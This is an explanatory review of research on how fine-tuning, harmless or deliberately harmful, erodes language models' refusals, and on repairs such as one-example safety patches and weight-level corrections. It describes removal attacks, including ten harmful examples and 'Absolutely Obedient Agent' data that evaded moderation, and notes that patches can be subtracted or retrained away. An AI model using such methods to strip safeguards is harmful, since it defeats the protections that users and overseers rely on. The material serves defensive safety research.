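# Restoring a language model's safety training after fine-tuning: accidental loss versus deliberate removal

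## Two ways a model's refusals are lost, and who can repair them

Safety restoration, or repair, is any step that brings back a language model's refusals after fine-tuning has weakened them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one customer or task. It can weaken refusals by accident, when the examples are harmless, and people can also use it to remove refusals on purpose. The repair often takes little work. It may be a few extra training examples or a change added to the model's weights, either of which is called a safety patch. Whether a patch protects anyone depends a good deal on who holds the model and what they can do once the patch is in place.

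### Safety training and refusals

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the next, and training adjusts them. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, some of it harmful, and nothing in that objective favours declining a request.

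Developers therefore add safety training. They train the model on written demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually on human judgments about which of two answers is better. The best-known method for this second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended result as a model that recognises harmful intent and responds with a refusal. The refusal can be as short as "I can't fulfill that request," which is how Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers when asked for instructions on robbing a bank.

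Safety training changes a model's weights by the same kind of procedure as later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can change those same weights again.

### Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA

A typical fine-tuning example has a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and the answer a that the model should learn to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum over all m examples as small as possible:

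Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability the changed model assigns to the desired answer, so the sum shrinks as those answers become more likely. If the examples are all recipes or tax questions, no term in the sum penalises the model for losing its refusals.

In full-parameter fine-tuning, Δθ can include a change to every weight. This takes a lot of computing resources for large models, and each customised copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W = W₀ + BA. B and A hold far fewer numbers than W₀. For example, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, B is 12,288 × 4 and A is 4 × 12,288, so together they hold about 98,000. For GPT-3, which has 175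 billion weights, Hu and colleagues applied this to only some of the matrices and cut the file that stores one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, as long as it was applied to all the layers. LoRA is also easy to undo, because anyone who has W and the two thin matrices can subtract BA from W to recover W₀. Any safety patch that is added to the weights can be subtracted in the same way.

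### Measuring what is lost

The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to the model and have a second language model judge each response. ASR is the fraction of responses judged unsafe. Some papers instead report a safety rate, the fraction judged safe, for which higher is better.

Figures from different papers are seldom directly comparable. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and their "harmfulness rate" counts only the fives, which makes it a strict form of ASR. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text, and counts only compliance. Models also differ before any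 fine-tuning. In the same paper, Llama-3.1-8B initially complied with 0.7% of harmful requests and Ministral-8B with 24.3%, so a repair that brought compliance back to 20% would more than restore Ministral-8B but would be a failure for Llama-3.1-8B.

ASR is also flawed because a model that refuses everything scores zero, the best possible score. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore require a defence both to keep harmfulness low after fine-tuning and to leave performance on the customer's task about the same as without the defence.

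### How researchers found the problem

In August 2023 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of its main models, on their own data. Four research groups then showed independently that fine-tuning could remove a model's safety training, in papers that Huang and colleagues date between 4 October and 9 November 2023. The second paper, by Qi and colleagues, became the standard reference, partly because it covered accidental loss of safety training as well as deliberate removal.

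Qi and colleagues took ten harmful instructions paired with harmful answers from a public dataset, uploaded them to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and trained for five epochs (passes through the data). The job cost less than $0.20. The share of test requests that drew a maximally harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. When they ran the same attack on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the share reached 50% after five weight updates.

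They then wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to call itself an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and to open its answers to innocent requests with a fixed statement of obedience. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the ten. In the last experiment, which involved no adversary, they trained for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers.

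| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

*Harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning, from Qi and colleagues. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.*

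The harmless datasets did much less damage than the attacks, but a customer who trained on them would have had no reason to check for damage. On Llama-2, higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes than Meta recommended generally increased the damage.

Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of refusals into the training data as a remedy. With 100 of these added to the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. With 500 added to the Alpaca dataset, it was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. The rate stayed above its original level in both cases. This was prevention during fine-tuning, not a repair in the sense used here, but several later repairs also use refusal examples.

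OpenAI is retiring the model used in these experiments and closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions have a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. OpenAI stopped admitting new organisations to the fine-tuning service on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

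Accidental loss also occurs in newer models than those in which researchers first saw it. Cao and colleagues made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight more recent open-weight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, which the researchers counted as weakened refusal. That share depends on which datasets they chose, so it is a poor guide to fine-tuning in general. The kind of data made most of the difference. With LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 of its runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the word problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which had refused to help with the bank robbery, began its answer with "Plan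 the heist" after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of mathematics.

The outcome also depends partly on chance. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart in compliance, and 26 points apart in one case, so a single before-and-after test of one fine-tune is weak evidence of how the next one will turn out.

Full-parameter fine-tuning did more harm than LoRA in the two models where Cao and colleagues compared them. On Llama-3.1-8B it left compliance between 54% and 84%, against 34% to 59% for the LoRA runs that weakened refusals. I would not read this as a protective property of LoRA as such, </br>

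## How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals and why the loss can be reversed

A model that stops refusing after harmless fine-tuning may have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may still have the distinction and answer anyway. ASR looks the same in both cases, but a model that has lost the distinction would need new safety training to rebuild it, while a small correction might be enough for one that still has it. Most of the evidence suggests that the model still has the distinction. Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They measured the loss of refusals in two models, looked for where in the network it happens, and reversed it with at most 50 examples.

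### The size of the loss

Guo and colleagues worked with two open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave one copy of each model extra safety training on 256 examples, and another copy extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both kinds of extra training reduced the attack success rate to 0% on 330 requests assembled by Qi and colleagues, as judged by GPT-4o mini. They then trained these copies and the released models for five epochs on 100 to 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly.

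| Model and extra safety training | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, 10,000 examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

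*ASR (%) before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca, averaged over two random seeds, from Guo and colleagues. "Full" means full-parameter fine-tuning.*

Full-parameter fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, only 25 weight updates at the batch size used, raised Llama's rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training gave little protection. Llama with 256 extra safety examples went from 0% to 85.7%, worse than the released model's 75.4%. On StrongREJECT, a separate set of harmful requests, the version with 10,000 extra examples refused 90.5% before the fine-tuning and 47.0% after it, close to the 44.8% for the model without the extra training.

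Fine-tuning on Dolly weakened refusals about as much as fine-tuning on Alpaca. Alpaca had a similar effect on a version of Llama that had learned its refusals by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. That model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0%.

With LoRA, Llama's ASR was 2.4% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The shorter run made about 20 weight updates, compared with nearly 800 in the longer one, so much of LoRA's apparent protection at 100 examples may come from how little training took place. Qwen held up better, with its ASR rising from 7.3% to 9.1%. Oddly, the two Qwen versions with extra safety training ended with a higher ASR than the one without.

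### How much the training settings explain

In the full-parameter runs, Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000. Guessing would score about 25, and few customers would keep a model that does little better.

Guo and colleagues argue that refusals are much more fragile than other abilities, but their full-parameter runs support this only in part. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, a Llama model they had previously trained on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 90.9% to 77.4% correct. This drop is much smaller than the change in ASR, but still substantial. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is better evidence, because Llama's ASR rose by 39 points while its MMLU score fell by only about 3.

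Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, blame poor training settings for most of the problem. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, varying the learning rate, the batch size, and the number of batches whose gradients are combined before each update. ASR was 16.0% with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best ones. The model trained with the best settings also scored slightly higher on a general instruction-following test. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ASR rose early and stayed high however long training continued. Guo and colleagues used this same rate in their full-parameter runs.

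Kim and colleagues explain the result with a "safety basin", a region of possible weights around the original model's where the model still refuses harmful requests. Large or erratic updates move the model out of this region. They tested the idea by adding random noise to the weights. At one noise level, the refusals had disappeared while general performance was still declining slowly. The attack success rate also tended to be higher in models whose weights had moved further from the original. Both results fit the claim, also made by Guo and colleagues, that refusals are more sensitive to weight changes than general ability is.

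Better settings do not fully prevent the loss in every model, though. They cut ASR from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. Also keeping a running average of the weights, so that they stay nearer their starting point, lowered ASR to 3.1% and 1.5%. Cao and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for their full-parameter runs, less than half the rate Guo and colleagues used, and Llama-3.1-8B still complied with more than half of harmful requests. Their batches were small, which Kim and colleagues would consider a poor setting. But a small batch and a moderate learning rate are an ordinary choice for a customer with little hardware, so the risk remains practical even if careful tuning can reduce it.

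### Whether a few unusual examples do the damage

The choice of data also matters, even when the settings stay the same. Kim and colleagues trained the same Llama-2 model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, and measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. One explanation is that some harmless datasets contain a few examples that make a model more likely to comply.

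The reasoning starts from gradients. The gradient g(z) of an example z is the direction in weight space in which the model's loss on z rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. A small update on z with learning rate η therefore changes the loss on any other example z′ by approximately:

−η ⟨g(z), g(z′)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Suppose z is a recipe and z′ is a harmful request with a compliant answer. If the inner product is positive, training on the recipe makes the compliant answer more likely, even though the recipe is harmless.

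He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this idea to select examples from Alpaca. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples gave an ASR of 13.0%, compared with 66.5% for 100 examples chosen by their gradients and 71.0% for 100 whose internal representations were similar to those of harmful examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, got a similar result by selecting statistical outliers, without comparing them to harmful examples. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2 scored 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and 3.47 after training on 100 outliers. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) builds on this work and tries to trace a loss of safety back to particular training examples.

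Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting gradients make the loss of refusals worse but are not necessary for it. To test the effect of a dataset without outliers, they trained Llama-3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that ranked lowest for conflict with safety. When they ranked the examples with a method from He and colleagues, the attack success rate was between 53% and 55% across the three versions of the model, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Ranking with the method of Guan and colleagues gave 62% to 71%.

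This test is weaker than it seems, because He and colleagues had already found that ranking examples only by similarity to harmful ones does not pick out safe data. The 100 lowest-ranked examples gave an ASR of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% from the 100 highest-ranked. When the ranking also took account of similarity to refusals, the 100 lowest-ranked examples gave an ASR of only 3.8%. Guo and colleagues describe a ranking against harmful examples alone, and their result is close to the 53.1%. Ranking by both similarities might have found 100 examples that left Llama-3.1's refusals mostly intact.

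Still, 100 randomly chosen examples were enough to break Llama-3.1's refusals. He and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs on Llama-2, and their random examples did far less damage, although their test requests and judge were different. The kinds of data that do the most damage also seem to vary between models, so a provider could not rely on a fixed list of risky data types. He and colleagues found random mathematics examples more damaging than random general instructions, mostly the reverse of what Cao and colleagues found.

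### Whether fine-tuning erases refusal or overrides it

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer adds to a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model uses the final hidden state to score each possible next token. Guo and colleagues propose that pretraining already gives a model some representation of harmful content, and that safety training mainly connects this representation to refusals. They call this connection "routing" and argue that harmless fine-tuning disrupts it close to the output. An earlier study from 2024, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, gives the idea some support because it found that common safety-training methods change the weights very little.

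#### Sharpness

Their first piece of evidence concerns how sensitive refusals are to small weight changes. For 100 harmful prompts xᵢ with refusals yᵢ, they calculated the gradient of the log-probability of each refusal, one block of weights b at a time, and combined the gradients into a matrix, the empirical Fisher information:

F_b = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ, where gᵢ = ∇ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

They call the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, the sharpness of the block. Moving the weights a small distance α in the most sensitive direction changes the refusal behaviour by roughly ½λα², so a small update to a sharp block can change that behaviour a lot.

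Extra safety training cut sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the part of the last layer that writes the layer's result back to the hidden state. The same measurement for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

The timing of these changes leaves the cause unclear. A refusal's log-probability tends to have a large gradient when the model assigns the refusal a low probability. Safety training makes refusals likely, so it should shrink these gradients, especially since Guo and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from their own safety-training data. Fine-tuning that makes refusals unlikely should enlarge the gradients again. The higher sharpness could therefore be a result of the loss of refusals rather than its cause.

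#### The logit lens

The second method, the logit lens, takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and scores the possible next tokens as if it came from the final layer. Guo and colleagues applied it just before the model writes the first token of its answer. They calculated a margin, which is the highest score among a set of refusing opening tokens minus the highest score among a set of compliant ones. A positive margin means that the top refusing token scores higher than the top compliant one.

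In the version trained with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. This is fairly direct evidence that the model keeps some tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply is stronger.

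#### Activation patching

To look for a cause, Guo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt through the model before and after the harmless fine-tuning. They copied the hidden state at one layer from the earlier model into the later one and measured how much of the margin came back:

effect = (m_patched − m_tuned) / (m_safe − m_tuned)

An effect of 100% means that copying one hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored the whole margin. The effect grew with depth, reaching 96.9% at the final layer. Copying in the other direction made the margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

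The experiment confirms that the two models differ in what they pass to the output, but it does not show that the difference begins in the last layer. After the final layer, the model only rescales the hidden state and scores tokens. Copying the hidden state at that point therefore copies nearly the entire decision, whichever layers produced it, so a figure close to 100% was almost guaranteed.

#### An independent test on 138 models

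Cao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the distinction survives, and they place the change earlier in the network. For each original model, they trained probes, simple linear classifiers that predict from a hidden state whether the request is harmful. They then applied these probes, without retraining, to the 138 fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction or stored it in a different form, the probes should have failed.

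They read the hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer, which is part of the fixed formatting that marks the start of the model's turn. They measured separation as the difference between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores.

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a Ministral-8B model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the separation, while models whose refusals had held kept 87%. Models whose compliance had risen more kept less of the separation at this point.

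The same pattern appeared for individual requests, scored on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca, a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 when measured just before the answer, and the model complied. A request about stealing personal information for fraud stayed near 1, and the model refused. When measured at the end of the request itself, both were still clearly on the harmful side.

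Some of the change just before the answer is unrelated to safety. A probe for request length also got worse there, though its decline followed the loss of refusals much less closely. New probes that Cao and colleagues trained on the fine-tuned models recovered only part of the lost separation, which suggests that some information does disappear at that point.

Models with weakened refusals began to diverge from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, so the difference was not specific to the last layer. In five of the eight models, it was visible by the halfway point.

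A probe can show that information is present in the hidden state, but the model may not use it. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and did not test whether the surviving signal could restore refusals. On requests from sources the probes were not trained on, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so the distinction may survive slightly less well than the main result suggests.

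### Why the first words of an answer matter

Both studies find the change at the point where the answer begins, as earlier research would suggest. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a pattern known as shallow alignment. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with its pretrained version on harmful requests. The difference between the two models' predictions, measured as KL divergence, was about 1.8 at the start of the answer and about 0.5 later. Bach and colleagues attribute the drop to a training signal that weakens as the response goes on.

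Harmless fine-tuning also acts most strongly on those first tokens, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). Chat models learn to open with a friendly phrase, while many task datasets start directly with the answer. The model has to unlearn its usual openings to fit the new data, which produces large gradients at the start of the response. A customer who only wants shorter answers could weaken refusals in this way without any harmful data. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2 on answers of different lengths, those of fewer than four tokens were especially damaging, which is consistent with this explanation.

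### Reversing the loss

If fine-tuning leaves the distinction in place, a small amount of training should be enough to restore refusals, and some repairs need only one safety example. Guo and colleagues found that in both model families, 10 safety examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones and returned ASR to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

They also restored some refusals without changing any weights, by making the fine-tuned model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

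Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase cannot teach a model anything about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge. This is only partly convincing, because almost any language model, even one with no safety training, would naturally follow an apology with a refusal. Stronger evidence is that the same phrase worked much better in the version with more safety training, which suggests that some of that training had survived.

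The speed of the repair is open to a similar objection, because refusals may simply be easy to teach. Only 256 examples brought the released Llama model from 6.2% to 0%, and Guo and colleagues do not report how many a model with no safety training would need. Cao and colleagues also cite other studies in which probes detected harmfulness in models that had only been pretrained. So a repair may depend largely on knowledge the model had before any safety training. The repair would still be easy, but its speed would be weaker evidence that the original safety training is intact.

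The repair restored refusals but did not undo the other damage from fine-tuning. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples scored 66.5 on MMLU before its 5,000-example fine-tune, 30.6 after it and 32.7 after the repair. In the versions with 10,000 extra examples, the repair lowered scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, by 11 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. Guo and colleagues do not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, and multiple-choice tests probably would not reveal it.

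These results are encouraging for a provider that wants to correct accidental damage, because it does not need to repeat the original safety training and may not need to know which of the customer's examples caused the problem. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a different analysis and similarly concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the model without erasing it. It uses this finding to design a repair that changes the weights.

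But a repair that takes little training may also take little training to undo. Guo and colleagues do not report what happened when they fine-tuned a repaired model again, and their other results give little reason to expect the repair to last. The Llama version with 256 extra safety examples also began at 0%, and it rose to 85.7% after 25 updates on harmless data. A customer who keeps training a repaired model would probably need to have it repaired again.

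A model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests can also survive deliberate removal of its safety training. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which training a model to comply with harmful requests left its representation of harmfulness at the end of the request almost unchanged. Deliberate removal may therefore be just as reversible as accidental loss for a provider that keeps the weights. It also takes few resources for anyone who has a copy of them, and a model can still answer a request that it represents as harmful.

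## Repair by training on a few safety examples

Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to undo the effect of 100 harmless ones. Zhang, He and colleagues report in *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026) that one safety example is enough, and that it works about as well after deliberate removal as after accidental loss. They designed the method for fine-tuning services, where the provider trains a model on a customer's data and keeps the weights. A provider often cannot tell which customers uploaded harmful data, so it needs a repair that takes little enough compute to apply to every model.

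### Choosing the example

Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions in 11 categories, mostly from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful answers out of a model). They had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal to each one, then searched the 256 instruction-refusal pairs for the one that would make the best safety patch.

A good patch should make the model respond to harmful requests as it did before the customer's fine-tuning, without changing its responses on the customer's task. The only way to find out whether an example does this is to train on it, so the search is a bi-level optimisation. The inner problem is to train the fine-tuned model on a selection of examples, and the outer problem is to score the resulting model and change the selection.

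Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ* the weights after the customer's fine-tuning, and π_θ(·|x) the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to possible answers to x. The vector w has one entry per candidate example, 1 if the search selects it and 0 if not. The outer problem is:

min over w of  E_harm[ KL(π_θ₀(·|x) ‖ π_θ(w)(·|x)) ] + E_task[ KL(π_θ*(·|x) ‖ π_θ(w)(·|x)) ] + λ‖w‖²

The inner problem defines θ(w), with training starting from θ*:

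θ(w) = argmin over θ of  E_safe[ −wᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ) ]

KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities. The first term compares the repaired model with the original on harmful requests, and the second compares it with the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. The last term has no effect if w contains only zeros and ones and the number of selected examples is fixed. It matters only when the algorithm allows values between zero and one to make the search easier to compute.

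The search produced the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" paired with the answer "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Zhang and colleagues used this pair in all their main experiments, so a provider would not have to repeat the search for each customer.

A provider may not need to search for safety examples, because it could probably write a suitable general refusal by hand. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate (ASR) to 95.2%, and then tried different refusals as patches. Three refusals of very general requests, such as "How can I cause damage?", each reduced ASR to between 0% and 0.3%. Refusals of more specific requests mostly did less well. For example, one about malware left ASR at 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice left it at 15.2%.

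When Zhang and colleagues ran the search on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations, it picked the request "Tell me something bad" with an answer that professes not to understand the question. This patch reduced ASR from over 95% to 0% in Llama-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1, even though the answer isn't a refusal. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their comparison of patches that the meaning of a refusal matters more than its wording, but an expression of confusion carries no information about harm. The result fits better with the view that the model can still refuse and needs only a little training to do so. However, ASR would also fall if the model had become reluctant to answer in general, so it cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

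### Results after harmless and harmful fine-tuning

The repair is ten epochs of training on the chosen example at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. With one example, that means ten weight updates, which took about a minute of GPU time for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Zhang and colleagues tested the repair after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks: maths word problems (GSM8K), database queries (SQL Create) and summaries of chat conversations (Samsum). They also tested it after fine-tuning on harmful questions with harmful answers, alone or mixed with the task data. They measured ASR on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, using a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark to judge the responses.

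| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5 | 23.6 | 12.1 |
| Maths problems | 7.6 → 0 | 29.4 → 16.4 | 14.5 → 9.1 |
| Database queries | 18.5 → 0 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 |
| Chat summaries | 30.9 → 0 | 45.2 → 18.5 | 33.9 → 10.3 |
| Chat summaries and 100 harmful examples | 99.1 → 0 | 98.5 → 17.0 | 99.1 → 10.6 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 → 0 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 98.8 → 10.0 |
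| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 → 0 | 100 → 17.0 | 100 → 10.6 |

*ASR (%) after fine-tuning and after the one-example repair, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The final ASR hardly depends on how much damage the fine-tuning did. Llama-3.1 ended at 0% whether it started the repair at 7.6% or 99.4%. Scores on the customer's task fell by at most 0.3 points. The method also lowered ASR in tests where the training data contained a backdoor or a harmful answer to the patch's own question.

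The harmless datasets here caused a fairly mild loss of safety. None is a general instruction set like Alpaca or Dolly, and Llama-3.1 reached 30.9% at worst, less than half its level after full-parameter training on Alpaca. But the repair worked equally well after harmful fine-tuning that had removed nearly all refusals, so it would probably have worked after a larger accidental loss too.

In every row, the repaired model has a lower ASR than the original. For example, the original Mistral had an ASR of 23.6%, and the repaired versions had between 16% and 19%. The patch therefore restored lost refusals and added some that the original model did not have.

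For Mistral, matching the original model is also a weak standard of safety. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that the same unmodified model explicitly refused only 16% to 18% of the requests in AdvBench, another standard set of harmful requests, so they excluded it from their experiments. This does not contradict the 23.6%, because an answer without a refusal can still be harmless. But if a model's safety training was weak before fine-tuning, it will still be weak after the provider repairs it.

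Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples, the minimum the service accepts. The repair reduced ASR from 12.4% to 0% in a model fine-tuned on database queries, and from 96.4% to 0% in one fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples. In the database test, GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, changed by only 0.02 points.

### Why one example might be enough

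Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the structure of the gradient. For each weight matrix in the model, the gradient of the loss on a safety example is a matrix G of the same shape. Singular value decomposition splits G into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

G = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece changes the weight matrix in a single direction, and σᵢ gives its size. The share of the gradient's energy in the k largest pieces is:

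CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / Σᵢ σᵢ²

The gradient from the safety example is low-rank in the sense that a few directions contain most of its energy. Matrices of this size allow thousands of directions, but 20 accounted for 86% of the energy in Llama-2, 92% in Llama-3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

They then compared the main directions of this gradient with those of the average gradient over all 256 safety examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap for the chosen question was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the model. If nearly all refusals push the weights in the same few directions, training on one refusal should work about as well as training on 256.

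The low rank of the safety example's gradient is weaker evidence than it seems. Each token in a training example contributes a rank-one term to the gradient of a weight matrix, so the gradient's rank cannot exceed the number of tokens. The safety example is only a couple of sentences long, and a recipe of the same length would also have a low-rank gradient. Showing that safety is special in this respect would require comparing its gradient with those of harmless examples of equal length.

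An experiment that used these directions to change the model is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took the k largest pieces and added them straight to the weights, with no further training:

Δθ = −αη (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ_k u_k v_kᵀ)

Here η is the learning rate and α sets the strength of the correction. Twenty directions were enough to bring safety back to its level before the harmful fine-tuning. In Llama-2, the attack success rate stayed relatively high when α was small and dropped sharply above 0.8, but above 1.2 the model refused so many harmless requests that its task performance quickly fell.

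Zhang and colleagues also argue that safety gradients point in a direction nearly opposite to harmful ones, so the patch cancels the harmful update. Low rank alone would not imply this, because two gradients can each have only a few important directions and still be unrelated.

### The convergence theorem and model size

Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem meant to explain why larger models do not need a longer repair. They treat the repair as plain gradient descent. Each step changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss L on the safety example. The proof makes two assumptions.

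The first is about curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Near each point on the path, some matrix H bounds the curvature from above. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its effective rank (its trace divided by its largest eigenvalue) is at most r. A small effective rank means the loss curves strongly in only a few directions.

The other assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

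½‖g‖² ≥ μ(L − L*)

L* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. Under this inequality, the gradient stays large while the loss is far from its minimum, so training cannot get stuck before reaching it.

A Taylor expansion bounds the loss after one step:

L_next ≤ L − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

The assumption about curvature gives gᵀHg ≤ ℓr‖g‖². With a learning rate of at most 1/(ℓr), each step then lowers the loss by at least ½η‖g‖², which by the second assumption is at least μη(L − L*). The remaining excess loss therefore shrinks by a constant factor at every step:

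L_next − L* ≤ (1 − μη)(L − L*)

Getting within ε of the minimum takes a number of steps of order:

r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L_start − L*)/ε)

This expression does not include the number of weights. It depends on the damage from the earlier fine-tuning only through the logarithm of the starting loss, so a much more damaged model might need only slightly more steps.

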